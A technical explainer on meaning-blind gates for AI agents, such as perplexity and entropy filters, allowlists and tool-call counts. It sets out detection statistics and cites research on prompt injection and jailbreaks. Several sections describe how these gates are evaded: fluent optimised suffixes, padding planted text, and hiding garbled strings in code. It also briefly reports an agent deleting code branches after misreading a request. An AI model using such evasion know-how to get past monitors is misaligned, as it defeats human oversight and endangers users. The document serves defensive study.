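# Meaning-blind signals for gating AI agent inputs and actions: what they catch and what they miss

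## What a meaning-blind gate is and how to judge one

A meaning-blind gate is a check on an AI agent that lets an input or action through, blocks it, or sends it for closer review, without interpreting the text. It uses measurements such as how long an input is, which characters it contains, how predictable its wording is, which tools the agent has called and how often, and whether an action is on a list of permitted ones. Most of these measurements are fast and take little compute, and an attacker cannot persuade them as one might persuade a language model. However, they miss anything that shows only in what the text means. The alternative is a content-reading monitor, a classifier or language model that judges an input or action by what it says. Much of the interest in meaning-blind gates is in what they add when used alongside such a monitor.

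### The agent and its two gates

An agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a mail client, a file system, a web browser or a payment service. The user sets a task, and the agent works on it in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments (the recipient and text of an email, say). Software outside the model runs the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before deciding on the next step. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents the record of a session as a sequence of such steps, each with a tool name, its arguments and the returned observation.

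A gate in this loop can check an input before the model reads it or an action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does both. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans tool outputs and adds a warning when the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, and a classifier judges each potentially harmful action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode by default from August 14.

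Gates differ in what happens after they flag something. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examines a system that either drops a flagged tool output or stops and asks a human, and Liu counts the task as lost in both cases. Claude Code returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another route, so a false alarm leads to one retry. Abbasi and colleagues study an audit of finished sessions, which can identify a compromised agent but cannot stop it.

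### What the gates are for

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to do what its designer intended it not to do, from prompt injections, in which an outsider tries to turn the system against its user. A prompt injection is indirect when the outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, a calendar entry or a product review. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that this works because many applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in one natural-language text, with no reliable boundary between them.

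A hijacked agent is one that has begun to act on planted instructions. The attacker's aim is very often data theft. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) breaks such an attack into a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. OpenAI also reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering. One that outside researchers reported in 2025 was written as a routine office email about restructuring materials, and it worked in half of the tests. Its characters and vocabulary would not look strange in an inbox.

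Some attacks rely on volume. An attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets through, or send a model huge numbers of individually harmless questions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to train their own models on the answers. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each.

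A gate on actions also covers cases with no attacker. Anthropic's list of past incidents includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading a vague request. No input filter could have caught that, because nobody had planted anything.

### Degrees of blindness

A rough way to judge how blind a signal is to meaning is to change the request and see whether the signal changes. Suppose an instruction to forward a report to Anna names Ivan instead. Its length and its mix of letters, spaces and punctuation stay the same. Neither measurement involves language, so both would work on a script that nobody can read. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text on average, is one step closer to meaning because computing it takes a model that has learned a great deal about language. It may shift a little with the name, but only because one name is more predictable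 there than the other, regardless of whether Ivan should have the report.

Matching against a list of suspicious phrases is blind in a different way, because it depends on the exact words but not on their purpose. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrasings typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches and, after review, confirmed 12,075 of them. Benign matches turn up in tutorials, documentation and news articles that quote an injection to discuss it.

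A program that counts calls can treat each tool name as an arbitrary label, but the name also carries meaning that a language model can use. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name from AlignmentCheck, a released monitor in which a language model judges an agent's actions, the monitor became noticeably worse at telling attacked sessions from harmless ones.

Text embeddings are not meaning-blind, because the original text can sometimes be recovered from them. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that a model produces from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some organisations store embeddings in place of text on the assumption that the text cannot be recovered. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes models trained to reconstruct text from embeddings alone. Using embeddings from one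 commercial OpenAI model, they reconstructed 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. The inputs were only 60 to 80 characters long, and two other embedding models gave lower rates. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also counts embeddings as content and keeps a separate metadata-only mode for deployments that restrict content inspection.

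A monitor that receives only part of the text is still not meaning-blind if it interprets that part. Claude Code's action classifier never receives tool results or the agent's own commentary, which keeps planted instructions away from it. But it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and it judges whether the messages authorise the commands, which depends on what both mean.

### Detecting and enforcing

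Some meaning-blind signals detect by producing a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the gate acts. Others enforce a rule that permits or forbids an action without scoring it. Claude Code, for example, checks a fixed allowlist before its classifier runs. The allowlist passes tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search.

A detector misjudges individual cases, and moving its threshold trades false alarms for missed cases or the reverse. A rule gives the same answer every time and fails in cases its author did not foresee. Anthropic, which has a list of permissions too broad to honour, concedes that any such list will be incomplete. The measures that follow are for detectors.

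### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. Recall, R, is the share of attacks it flags. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. The metadata-only mode in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* reached 0.64, so it would score the attack higher in about 64 of 100 such pairs. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a working gate runs at one threshold, usually one that keeps false alarms rare, and its performance at other thresholds doesn't matter. Liu therefore reports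 recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

None of these figures depends on how common attacks are. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, does. With prevalence π, meaning the share of all cases that are attacks,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a gate has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the gate flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless inputs, which is 999. About 8% of its 1,089 alerts are therefore real attacks. Perfect recall would raise that share to only 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

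Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought no one would care when the alarm went off.

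Detectors for agents also lose precision when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues trained one on tool counts and simple behavioural features, and it reached a respectable AUROC of 0.879. But at an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Published tests tend not to show this problem. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, so the precision figures are a poor guide to deployments where attacks are rare.

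The prevalence of injections is hard to estimate. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among their 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight per million. This is a lower bound, because they could find only wordings close to those on their list. At that rate, roughly one in 1,400 alerts from the gate in the example above would be real. The odds are quite different for an agent that reads the inbox of someone an attacker is targeting.

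The false-positive rate also depends on which inputs are tested and whether it is counted per input or per task. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with a near-perfect score on held-out test data still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the result doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary traffic, though a company whose staff write about security all day might see a similar rate. In Liu's tests, the widely used detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on one benchmark. Because a single flag is enough to block a task, it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

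Poor precision matters less when an alert only triggers a second check. In Claude Code's action classifier, a fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reduces this to 0.4% by reasoning about only the flagged actions. The second stage also lowers recall. On a small set of 52 real dangerous actions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

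Most benchmarks supply fixed attacks that weren't tailored to the gate being tested. Recall on such a benchmark estimates the chance of catching another attack from the same source, but it poorly predicts recall on attacks from other sources. Liu found that PIGuard, a detector that reads content, caught 95.1% of injections on one benchmark and 2.1% on another, at the same 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand full inputs from the first benchmark.

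Defences fail much more often against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, shapes the attack to pass it, and can discard every attempt that fails. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against such attacks, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors. An automated search that received the detector's score as feedback beat three of them in over 90% of cases and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%.

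Tests of Anthropic's auto mode show why a result has to be reported with the type of test. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newer models, but the testers had optimised those attacks against an older one. When the safety organisation Apollo Research built attacks to find the classifier's failures, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had hardened it. The first result is for a whole agent and the second is for one classifier, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

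Fixed tests are still useful because many attackers do not adapt. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed on the web, which suggests that most were copied rather than written to beat a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that detectors can stop unsophisticated attempts.

How well a meaning-blind signal resists attack depends heavily on who controls the quantity it measures. An attacker who plants an instruction chooses its length and wording, and can often change both without changing what it asks for. Abbasi and colleagues tested this on their detector with the AUROC of 0.879, which relied heavily on the length of tool results. Padding the planted text cut the detector's recall from 77.1% to 3.3%, but the study did not check whether the padded injections would still have hijacked an agent. The attacker has less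 control over which tools a hijacked agent calls, since that depends on the goal of the attack and on how the agent pursues it.

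## How perplexity filters work and how fluent attacks defeat them

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts poorly. It catches most machine-optimised nonsense but misses most attacks written in ordinary language, because perplexity depends only on wording, which the attacker controls.

### Computing the score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The filter takes the probability of the token that did come next, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the text. For a text x of n tokens, the perplexity is

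PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs over all n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The filter flags a text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Some implementations compare logarithms instead, which gives the same result.

The model that computes the perplexity score can be different from the one that runs the agent. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. However, a threshold tuned for one scoring model does not carry over to another because their perplexities are on different scales. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) lists this as a drawback and instead uses an N-gram model, which predicts each word from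 the few words before it, based on how often those sequences occur in a large body of text.

There is one narrow question for which perplexity is the best possible test. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that it is the optimal statistic for deciding whether a text consists of tokens drawn uniformly at random or of tokens drawn from the scoring model. With a vocabulary of V tokens, any particular random text of length n has probability V⁻ⁿ. The logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under the scoring model and its probability under random drawing is then

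n(log V − log PPL(x))

For texts of a given length, ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by perplexity. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other test can catch more random texts at the same false-positive rate. This guarantee does not apply to attacks in plain English, because they do not resemble random strings of tokens.

### Short bursts in long texts

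Because perplexity is an average, ordinary text can dilute a garbled passage. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 10 garbled ones with a perplexity of 10,000. The logarithms average to

0.9 × ln 20 + 0.1 × ln 10,000 ≈ 2.70 + 0.92 = 3.62

and e to the power 3.62 is about 37. A threshold of 1,000 would miss this prompt by a wide margin. At these values, about 63% of the tokens would have to be garbled before the whole text crossed the threshold. Dilution is worse for agents, which read long web pages and emails. Put the same ten tokens into a 1,000-token email, and its perplexity rises from 20 to only about 21.

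Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the text if any stretch exceeds the threshold. A ten-token window that lines up with the garbled passage scores 10,000. If the windows don't overlap and the passage is split evenly between two of them, each scores only about 450, so overlapping windows help.

Windows also create more chances for a false alarm. A short stretch averages over fewer tokens, so its score fluctuates more, and a single odd stretch is enough to flag a document. If each harmless window had a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a document with 100 windows would trigger a false alarm almost 10% of the time. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher threshold than one that scores whole texts. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* classifies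 individual tokens instead, using both the predictability of each token and information from its neighbours. Entropy detectors, a related family, measure how uncertain the model was before each token, regardless of which token then appeared.

Alon and Kamfonas built a classifier that uses prompt length as well as perplexity. They generated 1,407 prompts with greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, an optimiser that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. The search does not reward readability, so the strings come out garbled, and nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. They also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven data sets. Some of these had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, but many of these outliers were very short. A GCG attack is longer because it adds a string to a complete request. A classifier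 that also uses length can therefore ignore high perplexity in prompts too short to hold such an attack.

On test data this classifier caught 355 of 359 garbled attacks. Alon and Kamfonas measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. The classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a plain threshold of 1,000, which was close to the best threshold they found. Their figures work out to about one false alarm in roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. That rate is low, but the test prompts came from the same seven data sets as the training prompts, and real traffic would be more varied.

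The test also included 23 human-written jailbreaks, and the classifier caught none of them. Their perplexities were in the same range as those of ordinary prompts.

### The 2023 verdict

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the plain and windowed filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (September 2023), a month after Alon and Kamfonas. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed by design. The filters were meant to catch the 20-token garbled string that GCG added to the requests. With five scoring models, at most 1% of these attacks passed the plain filter, and none passed the filter with ten-token windows.

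Jain and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker by giving the optimiser a second goal of keeping perplexity low. With a modest weight on that goal, the attacks nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter. At that weight, the attacks also worked about as rarely as the harmful requests did without an adversarial string. It was difficult for the optimiser to produce strings that were both fluent and effective.

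Even then, the result depended on details of the attack, such as the length of the string. When Jain and colleagues shortened it from 20 tokens to ten, its average success rate rose from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed a filter with a ten-token window rose from 17% to 32%. They attributed the filter's strength to the difficulty of optimising text, since an attacker has to choose among separate words and can't make tiny adjustments as with the pixels of an image. They left open whether better optimisers would overcome this difficulty.

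The filters also flagged harmless instructions. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary requests, the plain filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9% on average. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the scoring model. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one harmless query in ten, and saw more promise in using the filter to select prompts for other defences to handle. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, at most about 1% of the windowed filter's alerts would be actual attacks at the 8.9% rate.

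### Harmless text with high perplexity

Short prompts are the clearest source of false alarms. In a text of n tokens, a token with probability p contributes a factor of p^(−1/n) to the perplexity, so a one-in-a-million token contributes a factor of about 16 in a five-token prompt but only 1.03 in a 500-token one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for the sentence "This film is good". Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises the perplexity to 1,045, above the threshold of 1,000 from Alon and Kamfonas's tests. Replacing "good" with "bad" instead reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237.

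Alon and Kamfonas found that some one-word prompts, such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", have no usable perplexity score. These replies make sense in a conversation, but on their own they give the model no earlier text to predict them from. Scoring a reply together with the preceding messages should help, but the reply would then have less effect on the score.

Alon and Kamfonas also saw high scores for short passages with program code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English, unusual symbols and languages other than English. Other languages scored high partly because the scoring model, GPT-2, was trained almost entirely on English text. A multilingual model should score them more fairly, but it would still predict rare languages less well than common ones. A filter with a single threshold would then wrongly flag speakers of rare languages most often.

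A coding agent's tool outputs consist largely of code, logs, file paths and identifiers, and a browsing agent reads pages full of web addresses. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, that code, web addresses and mathematics may trigger false alarms, and that a single threshold or window size may not suit every topic. Separate thresholds for each type of content would reduce the false alarms. But an adaptive attacker would then know to put a garbled string in code, because the threshold there would have to be looser than the one for prose.

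### Attacks that are fluent and effective

Perplexity still identifies garbled text well. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* tested it on fingerprints, secret queries that a model's owner can use to recognise an unauthorised copy. One fingerprinting scheme creates these queries with a GCG-style optimiser. Perplexity computed with the small model Llama-3.2-1B separated 128 such queries almost perfectly from real user messages in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

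Since 2023, attackers have gained ways to make prompts both fluent and effective. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, low perplexity has become a de facto constraint on attacks, and many jailbreak methods now satisfy it implicitly. Some optimisers build readable strings, while other methods have a language model write the attack, which makes it fluent without special effort.

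*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter against garbled and fluent attacks on agents. The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's response contains a planted instruction, and two agents built on the small models Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The filter's threshold was set at the highest perplexity among the original injections, so by construction it flagged none of them. With optimised strings added, the filter caught 65% of the cases with garbled GCG strings and 1% of those with strings optimised to be both fluent and effective.

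The 65% is well below the near-perfect detection that Jain and colleagues reported. Dilution may explain the gap, since the filter scored each tool response as a whole.

With the filter in place, the fluent strings succeeded in 76% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 61% against the Llama agent, while the garbled strings succeeded in 24% and 22%. Plain injections, with no added string and no filter, had succeeded in 56% and 9% of cases, so the fluent strings made the attack considerably stronger while evading the filter. The test was demanding for the filter because the attackers had full access to both the agent and the defence. The agents were also weak by current standards. Zhan and colleagues did not measure the filter's effect on harmless tool responses.

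### Planted emails and calendar entries

Shi and colleagues tested perplexity filtering on Google's Gemini models. In their scenarios, a user asks the agent to summarise an email or a calendar entry that contains a planted instruction to pass on the user's private information. They generated the instructions with three automated methods. Beam Search produces a garbled string, while Actor Critic and TAP produce natural language.

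In the email tests on Gemini 1.5, a filter calibrated to flag 1% of harmless emails caught 75% of the garbled attacks against the smaller Flash model and about 69% of those against the Pro model. It caught none of the natural-language attacks from either method, on either model. When the attacker optimised garbled attacks on Gemma 2, an open model, and then reused them on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter caught 90% of them while flagging about 0.6% of harmless emails.

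Shi and colleagues also tried different window sizes and found that 20 tokens worked best on their data, whereas Jain and colleagues had preferred ten. With 20-token windows, the filter caught 81% of garbled attacks with no false positives, and about 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

Detection rates like these can overstate protection, as the tests on Gemini 2.0 show. Shi and colleagues optimised each attack against an undefended model, then switched on the filter, again with a 1% false-positive rate, and reported the success of the best planted text from each method. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked and escaped the filter.

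| Attack method | Type of text | Best success, optimised without the filter | Best success, optimised against the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Garbled | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | Natural language | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | Natural language | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The garbled attack's 97.8% is compatible with the detection rates on Gemini 1.5 because the two figures measure different things. A filter that catches three out of four garbled strings still lets the fourth through, and an attacker who has generated several can use that one everywhere.

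Oddly, two of the three methods did worse when they optimised against the filter. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model gives an optimiser a poor signal, so the optimiser gets stuck even though the model is no safer. The lower figures are therefore no evidence of protection, since the attacker could always use the texts from the first round instead.

The Actor Critic result is harder to interpret. The method's best text succeeded 96.8% of the time with no defence and 65.4% with the filter on, which suggests the filter stopped some of the strongest examples even though they were natural language. A filter that stopped some texts from one method but almost none from another would still be a weak defence against an attacker who can choose the method.

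Shi and colleagues consider even a 1% false-positive rate high. If a task involved reading 20 emails and false alarms were independent, that rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of tasks.

### Jailbreaks from public forums

The fluent attacks in the agent and Gemini tests came from automated methods. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) instead audited 100 jailbreak prompts taken mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, along with some the researchers designed. The prompts use role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. The researchers tested them on six open-weight models and applied a perplexity filter with a sliding ten-token window at five thresholds.

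This gave 3,000 records, one for each combination of prompt, model and threshold. The filter flagged no prompts. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 records, and about three quarters of those successes were against IBM's Granite 4.1.

The 3,000 records are in effect one test of each of 100 prompts, because a prompt's perplexity under a fixed scoring model is the same whichever model the prompt is meant for, and a prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four. None of the 100 prompts crossed the lowest threshold, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 3% or 4% for prompts of this kind. The audit also lists 803 records as filtered by a "token-ratio heuristic", although no score exceeded a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that never fired.

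Still, catching none of 100 prompts is a bad result, especially since the attackers were not adapting to the filter. The prompts passed because people who want to persuade a model tend to write fluent sentences. Three years earlier, Alon and Kamfonas likewise caught none of 23 handwritten jailbreaks with a different filter.

Pratap and colleagues also argue that any threshold low enough to catch these attacks would block most harmless traffic, because the attacks have perplexity no higher than that of ordinary text. That may well be true, but they did not run the filter on harmless traffic, so they have not shown it in their audit.

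However, *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity filtering reduced the effect of one attack that uses readable text. In this attack, a tool provider rewords a tool's name and description so that agents choose it over equivalent tools. Promotional wording may stand out more in a tool description than in an email, because tool descriptions are short and formulaic.

### How far attack text overlaps with ordinary text

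Research on retrieval provides direct comparisons of attack text with harmless text from the same setting. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model, so an attacker who can add a document may influence the answer. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had language models write attack documents and compared their perplexity with that of the legitimate passages the system retrieved. They scored perplexity with Llama-2-7B and used three collections of questions and documents.

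On Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.548, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it reached 0.760. On the financial collection FiQA, it was 0.197 because the planted documents were usually more predictable than the genuine ones, so a standard filter would have removed mainly genuine financial text.

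Zhang and colleagues found that practical thresholds on HotpotQA produced too many false alarms. A rough calculation shows why. If the log-perplexities of attacks and harmless text follow bell curves of equal width, the HotpotQA AUROC of 0.760 corresponds to a recall of about 9% at a 1% false-positive rate.

An attack can also raise a document's perplexity without making it stand out. *Someone Hid It* (2026) compared modified documents with their originals and with whole collections of about 50,000 documents each. The modifications raised perplexity, but no modified document exceeded the highest value in its original collection. Most ranked outside the top 100, so deleting the 100 documents with the highest perplexity from each collection would have left most of the attacks in place.

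### Flagging text that is too fluent

If the filter instead flagged text with unusually low perplexity, an AUROC of A would become 1 − A. The score would rise from 0.197 to 0.803 on FiQA, the financial collection, but fall to 0.452 on Natural Questions and 0.240 on HotpotQA. The defender would therefore have to know in advance whether to flag high or low perplexity for each source of text. The right choice could also change whenever attackers switched to a different writing model, since it depends on how their text compares with the genuine documents.

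Even where the reversed rule works, it misses most planted documents unless it also flags many genuine ones. Under the same assumption of equal bell curves, an AUROC of 0.803 gives a recall of about 13% at a 1% false-positive rate. To catch half of the planted documents, the filter would have to flag about 11% of the genuine financial text. Flagging both extremes of perplexity avoids having to choose a direction, but it splits the allowed false positives between the two ends. If each end flagged 0.5% of the genuine text, the low end would catch only about 9% of the planted financial documents.

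A low-perplexity rule would flag genuine text that is highly predictable, such as contract clauses, standard notices, templates and passages that the scoring model has seen many times. Much of what language models write is also highly predictable, and many people now use them to draft ordinary emails and reports. In an office inbox, the rule would mostly flag form letters and messages written with an AI assistant.

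A lower limit would also be easier to evade than an upper one. An attacker can raise an attack's perplexity with little more than a few spelling mistakes, but needs a capable optimiser or a language model to write one with low perplexity.

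## Entropy shifts inside a prompt

An entropy-shift detector tracks how uncertain a language model is as it reads a prompt, and raises an alarm when that uncertainty stays unusually high. It is meant to catch fluent attacks that an optimiser appends to a request, which often pass perplexity filters. In tests on such attacks, it did somewhat better than windowed perplexity, but mainly because it adds up weak evidence over many tokens. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the detector.

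### Uncertainty before a token, surprise after it

Next-token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the tokens that could come next. At position t it is

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) log p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is close to zero when the model is almost sure of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible.

Perplexity is computed from surprisal, which is −log p for the token that appeared. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The entropy is about 0.33 whichever token follows. The surprisal is 0.11 if the likely token appears and 2.30 if the unlikely one does. Entropy therefore depends only on the preceding text, while surprisal also depends on which token the writer chose.

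To generate a readable attack, an optimiser needs positions where many tokens are plausible, so that it can pick one that helps the attack without looking odd. If it keeps picking the likelier candidates, surprisal stays moderate even though entropy is high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) built a detector on this intuition in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*.

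### How the running-sum detector works

The detector takes its entropies from the model that will answer the prompt, so it needs no training and no second model. It does need the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not expose.

The method starts with a baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before the user's message. Its centre, μ, is the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens. Its scale, σ, is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the tokens' entropies from μ. The factor 1.4826 makes σ equal to the standard deviation when the entropies follow a bell curve. Using medians keeps a few odd tokens from distorting the baseline. For entropies of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 6.0, μ is 2.5 and σ is 0.74. The ordinary standard deviation would be about 1.7, mostly because of the 6.0.

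Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised score, Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ)/σ. With the baseline above, an entropy of 3.5 scores 1.35. The detector adds these scores up as it reads:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), starting from W₀ = 0

The detector subtracts the slack, k, at every token so that small deviations don't build up. W cannot fall below zero, so a long stretch of very predictable text can't offset a later attack. The detector raises an alarm at the first token where W reaches a threshold h. It estimates that the attack began just after the last token where W was zero.

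Here is a short run with k = 0 and h = 3:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score Z | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Running sum W | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth token, and the estimated onset is the third. No single score comes near 3, so applying the same threshold to each token separately would have missed the attack. With k = 0.5, the sum would have reached only 1.9 and triggered no alarm.

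This running sum is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and was introduced by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954. It is provably the fastest way to detect a change at a given rate of false alarms if the observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. Neither condition holds here. Each token depends on the ones before it, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues use entropy as a rough substitute for the likelihood ratio that the theory requires, so they don't claim that their method is optimal. Using the wrong statistical model can make detection much slower. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a simple CUSUM took 41 tokens to detect that a model had begun to make things up, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.3.

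### Results on appended attacks

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request followed by an optimised suffix. The suffixes came from GCG, which produces garbled strings, and from AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA. Half of the 1,012 harmless prompts came from TyDiQA, which has questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, which has varied instructions. The researchers chose these prompts so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. As a result, perplexity over the whole prompt did about as well as guessing, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. Because of this deliberate matching, the result is weak evidence of how well perplexity filters work on ordinary traffic.

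The main measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On a test set that is half attacks, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. For each model, the comparison uses the windowed filter with the best of five window sizes.

| Model | F1, windowed perplexity | F1, entropy detector | AUROC, windowed perplexity | AUROC, entropy detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
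| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The improvement in F1 is real on the two Llama models, but on the other four it is smaller than the standard deviation of the detector's own F1 across the five test splits.

The entropy detector has a clearer advantage when harmless text is hard to predict. Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the harmless prompts with ones with about three times the perplexity and retuned all the thresholds. Averaged over the six models, the entropy detector's F1 stayed at about 0.82, while windowed perplexity's fell from 0.77 to 0.74. After the same change in an earlier, smaller data set, a windowed filter flagged 99% of harmless prompts, while the entropy detector flagged 18% of them and caught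 84% of attacks.

On Llama-2-7B, every alarm the detector raised on an attack also came inside the suffix. These attacks made up 79.6% of the prompts that set off the detector, and the other 20.4% were harmless. For windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts were attacks with the alarm inside the suffix, partly because many windows straddled the suffix's first token. With an alarm in the right place, an operator could cut out the suspicious passage and keep the rest.

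The false-positive rate is too high for a gate that blocks prompts. The figures for Llama-2-7B imply a recall of about 84% and a false-positive rate of about 22%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alert in 260 would be real. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for perplexity filters, the AUROCs in the table would correspond to a recall of only 15% to 33% at a 1% false-positive rate. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend the detector as a first stage, for instance to decide when a guard model should run.

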